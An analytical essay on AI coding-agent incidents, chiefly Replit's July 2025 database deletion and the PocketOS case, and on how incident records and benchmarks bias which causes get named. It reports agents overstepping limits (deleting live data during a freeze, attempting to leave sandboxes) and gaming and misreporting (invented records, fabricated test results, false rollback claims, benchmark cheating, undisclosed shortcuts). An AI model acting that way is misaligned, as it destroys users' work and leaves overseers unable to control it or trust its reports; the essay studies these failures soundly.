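Outsiders trying to explain why a Replit agent deleted a database in July 2025 have only one customer's posts, the screenshots he chose to share and a few company statements. Anthropic and AISI, by contrast, had the transcripts of their 2026 incidents and could rerun the models. People have proposed half a dozen explanations for the Replit deletion, some of which depend on an order of events that the public record doesn't establish.

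### Nine days in July

Replit runs a website where people build and host software. Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded the business community SaaStr, was using Replit's agent to build an app around a database of business contacts. He is not a programmer and was "vibe coding", which means describing a program in ordinary language and letting AI write it.

*Replit's AI Agent Goes Rogue* (Rebholz, 2025) follows the project through Lemkin's posts from its start on 10 July. By 13 July the agent was adding fake people to the database and had overwritten it without asking. *Replit's AI Agent Wipes Company's Codebase During Vibecoding Session* (Gil) also dates the fake people to day four, along with fake reports and a fake algorithm that made the app seem to work. On 16 July the agent admitted making up test results. The next day, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the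 bow' for vibe coding*, Lemkin complained that the agent had been "lying and being deceptive all day".

Jason Lemkin worked into the early hours of 18 July and found the database empty. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes his first post, in which he threatened "hell to pay" if Replit had deleted the data since his last session. 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* has the fullest text of his screenshots. In the first, the agent wrote that the database "appears empty" and that something since his last login had "cleared the data". It later wrote that it had run `npm run db:push` without permission because it "panicked" when the database appeared empty and thought the command would be safe. Running the command broke an order in the project's instruction file, replit.md: "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission".

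According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, Lemkin then asked the agent whether it had deleted the database "without permission during a code and action freeze", and it said that it had. When he asked it to rate the damage, it rated it 95 out of 100. It also told him that he could not roll the database back to an earlier state.

On 19 July Lemkin reported that the rollback had worked. On 20 July he tried to impose another freeze. He posted that no such freeze could be enforced, and the agent broke it within seconds. The same day Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged that an agent working in development had deleted production data, and called this unacceptable. Sources differ by a day on some of these events. Gil puts the deletion on day 8 and Tom's Hardware on day 9, probably because Lemkin was working past midnight.

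Some later reports combine separate events. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) says the agent fabricated reports and user data to hide the deletion. But the fake people of 13 July appeared five days before the deletion, so they can't have been a cover-up. Lemkin also described a database of 4,000 fictional people in a video, and The Register lists it among the agent's "other errors" without saying when the agent made it. That leaves only the first message about an empty database and the false statement about the rollback as parts of the alleged cover-up. On 23 July, four days after the data came back, Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* (2025) still reported that Replit had no rollback and that everything was lost.

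### How well each fact is supported

The facts that Lemkin and Replit agree on deserve the most confidence, and those that rest only on the agent's messages deserve the least, because an agent's confession is weak evidence even about what it did.

| Fact | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Lemkin had ordered a freeze | His posts, and the agent's quotation from replit.md | Good, though the full wording and timing are unknown |
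| The agent deleted live data | Lemkin and Masad | Strong |
| The command was `npm run db:push` | The agent's messages | Weak |
| The loss covered 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies | The agent's messages, repeated by Lemkin's company | Fair as a rough size, weak as a count |
| The agent invented people and reports | Lemkin's posts and video, and the agent's admissions | Fair, but from one side |
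| The agent wrongly ruled out a rollback | Lemkin, and Masad's remark that it lacked the right documentation | Strong |
| The data came back | Lemkin and Replit | Strong |

The agent's record counts and SaaStr's probably have a single source, the agent itself. The agent gave the number of companies as "1,196+", and *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, published by Lemkin's own company, SaaStr, gives the same figure, including the plus sign. Someone who had counted the restored records would have had an exact number.

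The agent's messages also overstated how much work it had destroyed. Landymore's *AI-Powered Coding Assistant Deletes Company Database, Says Restoring It Is Impossible* quotes it as writing that it had "destroyed months of your work in seconds", but the project was nine days old. Lemkin put his lost working time at about 100 hours, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, which adds that the data was real but the app was a demo.

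### Was the database already empty?

According to the agent, the database looked empty before it ran the command. Analytics India Magazine's *Replit AI Deletes the Company's Entire Database and Lies About it* describes the screenshots as showing the same order. If that order is right, the command can't be what first made the database look empty, yet Gil and others treat the command as the deletion.

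`npm run` starts a shortcut defined in the project's settings, and this one apparently used Drizzle, a tool for managing a database's structure. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) explains that push commands change a database to match the structure recorded in the code, and delete any data that no longer fits. But the agent wrote that Drizzle had reported "No changes detected". Taken at face value, that means the structure already matched and the push had nothing to delete. A push compares tables and columns, so it would report no changes even if every row was already gone.

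At least three histories fit the screenshots:

1. Something had already emptied the database, and the push did no further harm. The agent had overwritten data before. On 20 July Lemkin also found that it could not guarantee to run a unit test without deleting the database. Tests often clear their data before they start, so an earlier test could have wiped the contacts, although there is no direct evidence that one did.
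2. The data was still there, but the agent's queries failed to find it, perhaps because they looked in the wrong place. The push then destroyed it. In that case the shortcut did more than an ordinary push, or the "No changes detected" message came from a different run. Console & PC Gaming reports that the agent described dropping the tables and replacing them with empty ones, which would fit.
3. The agent got the order wrong, or made it up, while answering an angry customer.

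The agent also wrote that Lemkin had immediately said "No" and "Stop", but too late. If that is accurate, he was at the keyboard when the push ran, and the loss he discovered on returning to the project probably happened before the push. This is some evidence against the third history, but it again relies on the agent's account.

So the database probably looked empty to the agent before the push, but whether it was empty is unknown. Masad's statement doesn't resolve this, because it confirms that the agent deleted the data but doesn't give the command or the time. The database's transaction log would settle the question, as would Replit's checkpoints (saved copies of a project's state) if they were frequent enough to show when the contacts disappeared. Neither appears to be public, and The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* points out that Lemkin did not post his exact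 prompts or the full sequence of events.

### The explanations and the records that would test them

On 18 July Lemkin wrote that Replit "goes rogue during a code freeze", and headlines usually described the incident as disobedience. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) led with the agent's statement that it had panicked and violated explicit instructions. The agent disobeyed only if the freeze order was in the text the model received just before it acted. It probably was, but after nine days of work the scaffold could have dropped the order, as Yue believes happened with the deleted emails. The prompt from that moment would show whether the order was there, but it is not public.

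Lemkin said in his video that he had told the agent "eleven times in ALL CAPS not to do this", but it is unclear what "this" meant. The Register reports the remark straight after mentioning the fictional people, while SaaStr links the eleven warnings to the code freeze. Even if all eleven concerned the freeze, they would show that he gave the order clearly, but not that it was still in the model's context when the agent deleted the database. The agent's claim that it "panicked" adds little, since no log could confirm it.

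A more specific explanation is that the agent misread a database that appeared empty and thought a push was harmless. If so, it would have left the database alone if its queries had returned the contacts. This explains the loss only in the second history, because in the first the agent read the database correctly and the push made no difference to the loss. The raw query outputs, rather than the agent's description of them, would help to distinguish the two histories.

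Madden writes that deletions like this one "aren't really agent failures" but "tool failures", because database tools let anyone destroy data with one command and a flag to skip the warning. His company sells a tool without those commands, so he has both expertise and a commercial interest in this diagnosis. His explanation of this incident also depends on the second history. Replit could test it by publishing the shortcut's definition, a single line in the project's settings.

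The shared-database explanation is much better supported. According to heise online, Replit used one database for previewing, testing and running an app. In an announcement collected by PulseAugur, Replit wrote that its apps had used a single database until then. Masad's statement amounts to the same diagnosis, and SaaStr calls the arrangement "the biggest issue". The explanation also holds in all three histories, because in each of them work on the app could reach the live contacts. The term "production database" is slightly misleading here because the project had only one database, whereas the agent in the invented incident picked the wrong one of two.

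Two days after the deletion, in a post quoted by The Register, Lemkin gave another explanation, that users of such apps had "no way to enforce a code freeze". His freeze was a request in the chat and in a text file, and the agent could still make changes throughout. Replit later introduced Plan Mode as a new way for users to discuss a project with the agent without starting any changes to the code, which suggests that they previously had no way to enforce a freeze. The second broken freeze, on 20 July, fits both this explanation and disobedience. The two explanations are compatible, because the model issued a command it had been told not to issue and nothing in the scaffold stopped it.

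The Stack was less sympathetic to Lemkin. Replit's introductory documentation already described a rollback that covered "any database changes", so he could have found out that the agent was wrong about rollback. Masad also took part in Fast Company's *Replit CEO*, an exclusive billed as an account of what really happened. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* reproduces its opening, which denies that this was "a catastrophic software failure" and warns that vibe coders might overestimate or misunderstand what agents can do. The warning is the magazine's own framing and is more about the customer's expectations than the agent's command.

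The relevant records are mostly public, and they contain evidence both for and against blaming Lemkin. He overlooked one safeguard and wrongly assumed that another existed. SaaStr asks "Our fault?" about the shared database and answers that it never expected the preview and development databases to be the same. But Replit advertised itself as "the safest place for vibe coding" and promoted the story of a manager with "0 coding skills" who had built software with it. Such a customer could reasonably expect the product to separate test data from live data, or at least to explain that it didn't. Lemkin's expectations help to explain why real contacts were in the database and why he believed for a day that they were gone, but not why the agent deleted them.

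### What Replit fixed

Masad promised a refund and a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened". He did not explicitly promise to publish the postmortem, and Replit does not appear to have done so. Replit's *Doubling down on our commitment to secure vibe coding* is an announcement of new features that mentions Lemkin's case. Those features are the best public evidence of what the company thinks caused the deletion.

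Replit's first change was to separate development and production databases automatically, which Masad said would prevent such a deletion "categorically". The chat-only mode addressed the complaint about freezes. Replit also gave the agent better access to its documentation, because Masad blamed the false rollback claim on the agent lacking "the proper internal docs". Missing documentation can explain why the agent didn't know about the rollback. It explains less well why the agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database, because missing documentation would not have led it to believe that.

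Replit's announced fixes show what it was able and willing to change, but are weaker evidence of how it ranked the causes. None of them was a different model. The simpler explanation is that the agent ran on Anthropic's models, which Replit could not retrain, though Replit may also have thought the model's behaviour was unimportant. It may also have chosen fixes that were nearly ready, since Masad announced the separation of development and production databases after a single weekend, and Lemkin had written on 19 July that Replit was promising improvements soon.

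*Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit*, a December 2025 Replit post by Thom, explains that development and production had shared one database because this made changes simpler, at the risk of trouble when an app was deployed. The post describes Replit's agent as working for a user "who may not be aware of why" separation matters. That comes close to accepting Lemkin's side of the argument about expectations.

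The fix also doesn't fully protect production data. According to Replit's *Development and production*, the agent can't modify the production database. But when the user publishes the app, production receives any changes the agent made to the structure of the development database, including deleted tables. Emptying a table in development can therefore no longer affect the live data, but deleting the table could still cause a loss if the user then publishes without noticing. SaaStr had a similar reservation about the chat-only mode, which lets people talk safely but does not enforce a freeze once they go back to building.

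### Why each party names a different cause

Most of these explanations are about different questions. Disobedience and the misread database are about why the agent acted as it did, the shared database and the unenforced freeze are about what made the deletion possible, and the rollback explains why the loss lasted about a day. The argument over documentation and advertising is mainly about responsibility. If the agent did delete the contacts with a command it issued during the freeze, the data would have survived had the agent obeyed, had the scaffold blocked the command, or had the app used a separate database for development. Each of these three failures would then be a but-for cause, and more evidence for one would not weaken the case for the others.

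People nevertheless tend to call one of them "the" cause, a habit philosophers call causal selection. Hart and Honoré, the legal philosophers whose work the NESS test builds on, held that people usually select whatever departs from what normally happens. They attribute a house fire to a dropped cigarette rather than to the oxygen in the air, but they would name the oxygen if a fire started because it had leaked into a factory chamber normally kept free of it.

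What counts as normal depends on the observer. Every Replit app used a single database at the time, so Lemkin's setup looked normal to Replit customers, but Rebholz, who works in security, calls testing on a live application "an absolute no-no". An assistant that ignores a written order is shocking by the standards of human employees, but an engineer who expects language models to ignore orders sometimes will find it more surprising that anyone gave one access to live data.

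Lemkin's own explanation moved in this direction, mostly because he changed his mind about what to expect from an agent, though he had also learned a little more about Replit. On 18 July he blamed an agent that had gone rogue. A few days later, heise online reports, he was warning that agents can't be trusted "by design" and that users should assume an agent will touch any data it can reach. SaaStr's later account put the shared database first on its list.

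People also select causes that someone could fix, often someone other than themselves. SaaStr's list of five problems consists almost entirely of things for Replit to change. The Stack says customers should read the manual. Madden's remedy is a better database tool, though he admits that older versions of his own company's tool suggested wiping the database when they got stuck. Masad is the exception, since he named a fault in his own product. His engineers were already repairing that fault, and naming it let him offer customers a complete solution, which he could not have done by blaming the model.

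The shared database is the most useful cause to name when deciding what to repair, because separating the databases protects the live data from many mistakes besides this one. That does not show that the model's conduct played only a minor part in the deletion.

### Reruns that would have settled it

The easiest test needs no language model. Replit must have had a saved copy of the data, because the rollback worked. An engineer could have restored that copy on an isolated machine and run `npm run db:push` with the project's code as it stood on 18 July. If the contacts survived, the push did not delete them, and the investigator would have to search the earlier log for whatever did. If they disappeared, the second history would become much more likely, and the agent's choice would be worth studying.

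To test whether "panic" over an empty database led the agent to run the push, the investigator would rerun the agent from just after the empty query results, in disposable copies of the project. In one group of copies the results would stay empty, and in the other they would list the contacts. If the agent ran the push about as often in both groups, the panic was probably an explanation it gave afterwards and not the cause.

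In a second comparison, the investigator would remove the freeze order from the text the model received, leave it where it was, or repeat it as the latest message. If removing the order made no difference, the agent disobeyed only in the sense that the order did not influence it. If repeating the order stopped the push, as a late reminder usually stopped Mythos 5, its position in a long session would be part of the explanation.

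These reruns would need to use the right model, but public reports differ on which one it was. According to heise online, Lemkin was apparently using Claude Sonnet 4 by then, in place of the more expensive Opus 4, while The Stack describes a combination of the two. Replit's logs would presumably show which model issued the command. The shared-database explanation can be checked without reruns, because the connection settings show what the agent could reach. Reruns also could not settle whether Lemkin should have read the documentation or Replit should have warned him.

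## How the public record favours some causes over others

Anyone who wants to know which causes are common usually has to start from public cases. A case becomes public only if somebody notices it, traces it to an agent and tells others, who then pass it on. Incidents with some causes become public far more easily than incidents with others.

### From a loss to a database entry

Total losses are easy to notice. Grigorev discovered his because his course website stopped loading. If an agent miscalculates some prices or drops a few rows from a table, months may pass before anybody checks, and by then the logs that could explain the change may be gone. An agent's own report can also make a loss harder to notice. In the invented incident, the agent reported success, so the developer had to discover the missing data without its help.

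The victim then has to connect the loss with the agent. This is easiest for someone who had explicitly forbidden the action. A user who gave vague instructions may blame the instructions, fix the result and forget about it. People can also blame an agent wrongly. In one case discussed on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, a developer reported that Claude Code was destroying unsaved work. The developer later found that a home-made tool was causing the losses by repeatedly resetting the folder to match a remote copy.

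People have reasons not to post about a loss. Employees may have signed confidentiality agreements, and few companies want customers to know they nearly lost their data. Grigorev teaches Terraform, the infrastructure tool involved in his loss, and found the story "a bit embarrassing" to tell. One reader advised him to "put the shovel down sooner". Someone who gave an agent a vague order has to admit a mistake, which is harder than posting as the victim of an agent that defied a clear order.

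People are less likely to post about an incident if they recover from it quickly. Before the PocketOS incident, the company's hosting provider, Railway, gave customers 48 hours to undo deletions made on its website, but deletions made through its API, the interface that programs use, were immediate. Railway then added the same delay to API deletions. Agents could now make mistaken deletions through the API just as often as before, but fewer cases would appear in the public record.

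Readers and journalists prefer a story they can quote, and a badly chosen permission setting gives them little to quote. The three press headlines in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469*, the entry for PocketOS, all mention that the deletion took nine seconds. One also quotes the agent's statement that it "violated every principle I was given", but none mentions the access token that made the deletion possible. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* includes the agent's apology, "Sorry, typo".

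### How 10% becomes 62.5%

Suppose agents cause 1,000 incidents in a year, each with a single cause. The percentages in this table are invented, and each applies to the incidents that passed the previous stage.

| | Defied prohibition | Vague instructions | Wrong permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 100 | 600 | 300 |
| Someone notices | 100% | 50% | 80% |
| The victim traces it to the agent | 80% | 40% | 50% |
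| The victim posts about it | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| The story reaches the press and a database | 25% | 10% | 10% |
| Overall chance of becoming public | 10% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Public cases | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Share of all incidents | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Share of public cases | 62.5% | 18.75% | 18.75% |

Defied prohibitions are the rarest cause of incidents but make up 62.5% of the public record. An incident has to pass four stages to enter that record. Compared with an incident caused by a vague instruction, one caused by a defied prohibition is twice as likely to pass each of three stages and 2.5 times as likely to pass the other. These advantages multiply, so it is 20 times as likely to pass all four (2 × 2 × 2 × 2.5 = 20).

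If cause i produces nᵢ incidents and each has a chance qᵢ of becoming public, the cause's expected share of the record is about nᵢqᵢ / Σⱼ nⱼqⱼ. A researcher who knows only the public cases can't tell how much of that share is due to the number of incidents and how much to their chance of becoming public.

Collecting more cases in the same way doesn't correct the bias. With 10 cases out of 16, the 95% confidence interval for the share of defied prohibitions is about 39–82%. With 100 out of 160, it narrows to about 55–70%, which is still far above the true 10% because the interval accounts only for chance, not for bias in how the cases were collected.

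Trends in the public record can also mislead. If journalists lose interest in disobedient agents and the chance of a defied prohibition becoming public falls from 10% to 5%, such cases drop to 45% of the record (5 of 11). Readers might conclude that developers had made their agents more obedient, even though the agents had not changed.

Real incidents usually have several causes, so selection also affects which cause people name. PocketOS is a good example.

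### PocketOS according to its founder and its host

On 24 April 2026, an agent from Cursor, a maker of AI coding software, deleted PocketOS's data while running on Claude Opus 4.6. The next day, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posted a long account on X titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He blames Cursor's safeguards and several features of Railway: an API that deleted a storage volume without confirmation, a token with far more power than its purpose required, and backups stored in the same volume as the data. He leaves the model's responsibility for a later post.

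Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives the company's version in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Abdelwahab agrees with Crane that the token was too powerful and that the deletion was immediate. Crane wrote that every Railway token is "effectively root", or able to do anything, but Abdelwahab lists narrower types, including tokens for a single project, while conceding that Railway's token page didn't make the choice obvious. Crane also believed that the latest recoverable backup was three months old, but Abdelwahab writes that Railway keeps disaster backups at another site as well, and that the customer got all the data back.

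The difference is partly due to timing, because Crane wrote about 30 hours after the deletion, before the recovery. Crane and Railway also had interests to protect. Crane had contacted lawyers and invited reporters to message him, and Railway wants people to use its service with agents. The Daily WTF, a site about programming blunders, pointed out that Crane's company had stored the token in its code, which Crane's list of failures omits.

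The agent's confession is weaker evidence of disobedience than the headlines suggest. The longest rule it quotes prohibits "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user requests them, but the agent deleted the volume through Railway's API, not through git, a program that tracks versions of code. It extended the rule by analogy when Crane asked for an explanation. It also quoted an order never to guess, which fits better, since it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. So there is some evidence of a broken rule, but much better evidence of excessive permissions, because the customer and the host agree about those. In the 1,000-incident example, PocketOS would fit better under wrong permissions, but one headline about it says that the agent "goes rogue".

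Secondary reports also get simpler facts wrong. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) dates the deletion to "Friday, April 25", but April 25 was a Saturday. It also puts the view count of Crane's post at 4.5 million.

A case eleven days earlier drew much less attention. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer called antjanlaban reported using the same API command and deleting the wrong one of two volumes, the one with the production data. A Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent, and the thread later closed automatically. The customer wrote "I deleted" and mentioned no agent, so readers can't tell from the thread whether one was involved.

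The two cases suggest that publicity may affect an incident's outcome as well as how widely it is known. Railway recovered the data of the customer with millions of readers and changed its API. The other customer may also have recovered their data, perhaps privately, and the two volumes may have differed in ways that affected recovery. But the final losses recorded in a database could partly reflect how much attention the victims attracted.

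### Three tellings of one mistake

Grigorev gave the fullest public account of any of these losses, but his description of the cause changed as he retold it. He wrote on X that "Claude Code wiped our production database", in a post reproduced in deepakness's *Claude Code wiped entire production database*. In the newsletter article that the post promoted, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*, he wrote "This incident was my fault".

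Terraform creates and deletes cloud infrastructure, and keeps a "state file" listing what it manages. According to the article, Grigorev had left this file on his old computer, so Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as missing and began to create duplicates. He stopped it and asked Claude Code to remove the duplicates. Meanwhile he copied over an archive containing the old state file, and didn't notice when the agent unpacked it and replaced the current file. The agent then proposed deleting everything Terraform had created, which sounded sensible to him, but the old state file included the live course platform.

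In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he added that he had been running the agent in a mode that skips permission checks, and that he had explicitly told it the existing system was production and must not be touched. He still didn't blame Claude, because he had seen and approved the final command.

A researcher with only the article would probably classify the cause as poor supervision or a swapped file. With the interview, they could classify it as the agent defying a prohibition. Neither would be a mistake, since the prohibition and the approval were both part of what happened. The agent had also advised its user at the start to keep the two projects separate, but no catalogue of agent failures would have a category for that warning.

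Public accounts of the incident also differ on the cause. In its title for the incident, the AI Incident Database says that the agent reportedly deleted the infrastructure. The article filed under that entry, Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* (2026), attributes the loss to "improper supervision" in its opening paragraph.

### One Reddit post, four articles

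In September 2026 a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 working files in 103 seconds. The most detailed press account, from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, is *«Я щось зламав»* ("I broke something", 2026), which is what the agent told the developer after the deletion. The developer had asked the agent to repair copies of some files and leave the originals alone. Ten of its eleven tasks went well. The last involved rebuilding a test environment with 614 Windows junctions, which look like folders but point to files stored elsewhere. The agent treated them as ordinary folders and followed them to the originals. It deleted about 55,550 files, but was supposed to delete only about 7,300.

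Journalists emphasised different parts of this story. On 25 September, TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* described an agent "going rogue on your own files". Two days later, the same outlet's *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) put the apology in the headline and summed up the case with internet slang for someone who asked for trouble. Only SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* named the technical cause in its headline.

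The developers who replied on Reddit mostly criticised the lack of a remote backup. General readers may therefore favour disobedience as the cause while programmers favour bad practice, and both groups may overlook the junctions. The four articles also amount to a single source. InternetUA and SC Media UK cite TechRadar, which relied on a Reddit post that is no longer online.

### How two databases collect cases

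The OECD's monitor collects incidents automatically from news outlets, according to a note on the AI Incident Database's site. The monitor therefore can't include a loss that no outlet covers. AI writes the summaries, and the OECD says they don't represent its official views.

These summaries often preserve the earliest and most severe account of an incident. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), dated 7 March, says that Grigorev "lost 2.5 years of data", although Amazon had restored the database on 27 February. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to "permanent data loss", although the rollback worked. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes the deletion to a misinterpreted task and mentions neither the token nor the recovery.

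Counting the monitor's entries can also mislead because a single entry may cover several incidents. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) covers deletions reported by several developers, while the PocketOS incident has its own record.

The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public and has human editors. Its PocketOS entry is more accurate than the OECD's, since it includes the powerful token and Railway's help with the recovery. But software assigned the entry's cause categories, which give "AI" as the main cause and "lack of capability or robustness" as the type of risk. A researcher who downloaded only those categories would not learn about the token.

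The database also groups a new case under a known one, as a "variant", if both have the same causes, harms and AI system. This keeps the list readable, but fifty near-identical losses from vague instructions could appear as one incident. Unlike other incidents, variants don't need a report from outside the database, so it can include cases that never reached the press, but only if they resemble one that did.

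The number of reports per incident is a poor measure of harm. The database has 29 reports about a security robot that ended up in a fountain in 2017, compared with five for Replit, three for PocketOS and two for Grigorev.

### Cyera's 188 cases

Security companies also compile collections of incidents. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* presents 188 cases in which agents caused damage "without any attackers involved". Cyera sells data-security software, including Agent Guardian, so it benefits if the problem looks large. That doesn't make the cases false, but the collection excludes incidents involving attackers, which limits what anyone can learn from it.

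Because Cyera's collection excludes incidents involving attackers, it can't show whether accidents are more common than attacks. The exclusion also raises the share of every remaining cause. If attackers were behind all the cases of untrusted instructions in Wang and colleagues' catalogue, applying Cyera's rule would leave 117 of the 199 replicable incidents and multiply every other cause's share by 1.7. The effect would be much smaller for real losses alone, because so few of them involved prompt injection.

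Recording only incidents that caused damage also skews the record. Suppose half of all databases that agents delete have a separate backup, and their owners restore them so quickly that nobody counts any damage. Every recorded case would then involve a missing backup, although only half of the deleted databases lacked one. A collection of damaging cases will always make whatever turns a mistake into damage look nearly universal. That is useful for deciding what to protect, but it doesn't show why agents make the mistake.

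### What a biased record can prove

One well-supported case is enough to prove that a kind of failure can happen, even if the case became public in an unusual way. When Crane reported the deletion, Railway's chief executive replied that it "1000% shouldn't be possible", according to Crane. Railway's own account later confirmed how it happened. The evidence is strong because the customer and the host agree on the command, the token and the lack of a delay, despite their opposing interests. The case of the 48,000 files is weaker. A single report may not be enough, since one developer blamed Claude Code for what was a bug in a home-made tool.

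A detailed account can also establish a mechanism that others can test. Docker, a company whose software isolates programs from one another, describes an incident in which Claude Code had accidentally created a folder named with a tilde (~), which on the command line means the user's home folder. When the agent tried to delete the new folder, the command deleted the home folder instead. Anyone with a disposable computer can test that command without knowing how often agents make this mistake. Prisma, which makes database tools, describes another testable case, in which a request to add one field led to 87 tables being deleted because a settings file pointed to the production database.

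Unrelated cases with similar mechanisms are stronger evidence together than either case alone. Grigorev and Crane used different hosts, yet both lost access to recent backups along with the database, even though the host still had a copy. Two cases can't show how often this happens, but they are enough reason for other companies to test whether their backups would survive the loss of a database.

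The public record also gives a minimum count for each cause. If ten public incidents are correctly attributed to an agent defying a prohibition, at least ten such incidents occurred. But the record can't show that one cause is more common than another, or that one product is more dangerous. PocketOS, Grigorev's loss, the 48,000 files and the deleted home folder all involved Anthropic's models or its coding agent. Those agents may be unusually destructive, but they may also have more users with something to lose, or users who are more inclined to post about incidents. To distinguish between these explanations, a researcher would need to know how many sessions ended without harm.

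## Estimating how common each cause is from benchmarks and log searches

Estimating how common a cause is requires a count of the incidents with that cause, a count of the sessions in which such an incident could have happened, and a rule for choosing those sessions. Collections of public cases supply only the first count. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* presents 3,607 reports from users of AI agents. Its classifier labels 43.4% of them as overeagerness and 17.2% as destructive actions, and a report can have several labels. These percentages are shares of reports, so they don't show how often agents do either thing. The site publishes only reports that the classifier labelled with at least 90% confidence, which probably favours clear-cut cases.

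The choice of denominator can change a rate a great deal. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three different prompts and audited all 1,518 runs. With the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of runs, but only 26.1% without cheating. Passes that involved cheating were therefore 15.4% of these runs and 37.1% of the passes. The paper also reports a 33.0% tendency to cheat, which presumably includes failed attempts. Two earlier audits cited in the paper found cheating in 0.3% of logs and 3.4% of successful runs. Those audits may have missed cases, but they also used different denominators.

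### Benchmarks

A benchmark has a known denominator because its designers decide how many times to run each task. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of its safety tests. One test measures reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the checks on a task while defeating its purpose. Each of the 20 models' scores is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the highest score was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

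Some of this cheating resembles a real incident that Faisal describes. An agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software builds deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

The scores are percentages of runs, although Faisal calls them percentages of scenarios. The test runs each variant of a scenario five times, and 0.8% of 25 scenarios would be only a fifth of one scenario. However often the test repeats them, 25 scenarios are a small sample of the situations an agent can meet. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be chance, but the order of models with similar scores is uncertain.

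Developers run their own tests and publish the results in system cards, which accompany new models. According to Anthropic's card for Mythos 5, the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, but in tests it behaved roughly like Opus 4.8. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic built the simulated hacking exercise in which Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about twice as often as Opus 4.8. Anthropic says it had never before tested an exercise that both mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. The earlier tests could not reveal a difference that appeared mainly under those conditions.

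Two tests of reckless behaviour can rank the same models in opposite orders. In Anthropic's hacking exercise, 27% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs included a severely harmful action, compared with 33% for Mythos 5.1. When Anthropic tested whether models would try to leave their sandbox during ordinary coding work, Sonnet 4.6 tried in 70% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none.

### How the scenario writer sets the mix of causes

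A benchmark measures how often an agent misbehaves in a given situation, but its designers decide how often each situation occurs. Suppose an agent does harm in 10% of runs where it has a clear prohibition and in 60% of runs where its instructions are vague. In a benchmark with 20 prohibition scenarios and 5 vague ones, vague instructions would account for 60% of the harmful runs. With 5 prohibition scenarios and 20 vague ones, they would account for 96%. If every scenario had a clear prohibition, vague instructions could not appear among the causes.

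Task wording can also make it unclear which cause a benchmark is measuring. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated a test in which OpenAI's Astra model had to show its "ability to play chess" and could reach a chess program on the same machine. Astra used the program in all 20 runs and never disclosed it. When Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" as what the model can work out for itself, Astra used the program in none of five runs. A grader could count the first 20 runs as cheating, but Hoang thinks the instructions were ambiguous. Astra's failure to disclose the program is harder to excuse, but a catalogue that recorded all 20 runs as rule-breaking would overstate how common disobedience is.

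According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic uses "reckless" for ignoring explicit or common-sense safety constraints. A count of reckless actions therefore combines cases where an agent ignored an explicit prohibition with cases where nobody stated the rule.

Some benchmarks deliberately create opportunities for misconduct. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants detectable shortcuts in coding tasks, so a program can identify cheating without a human or model judge. This makes the count of cheating cases more reliable. But the resulting rate applies only to tasks that contain such a shortcut. To estimate how often its own agents cheat this way, a company would also need to know how many of its tasks contain one.

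Anthropic likewise doesn't know how often the conditions in its hacking exercise, such as an impossible task or unclear authorisation, occur in ordinary use. To estimate a real-world rate, a researcher must multiply the rate of harm under each condition by how often that condition occurs, and add the results. For example, if a third of impossible tasks lead to a harmful action, they would cause harm in about 0.03% of all sessions if one session in 1,000 involves an impossible task, and in about 1.7% if one in 20 does.

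Test awareness can also make the measured rate of harm under each condition too high or too low. In Anthropic's exercise, Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of the runs with severe harm. In the other 24%, it treated the infrastructure as real but dismissed the people as bots or actors. Everything was simulated, so these runs are uncertain evidence of what the model would do to real people.

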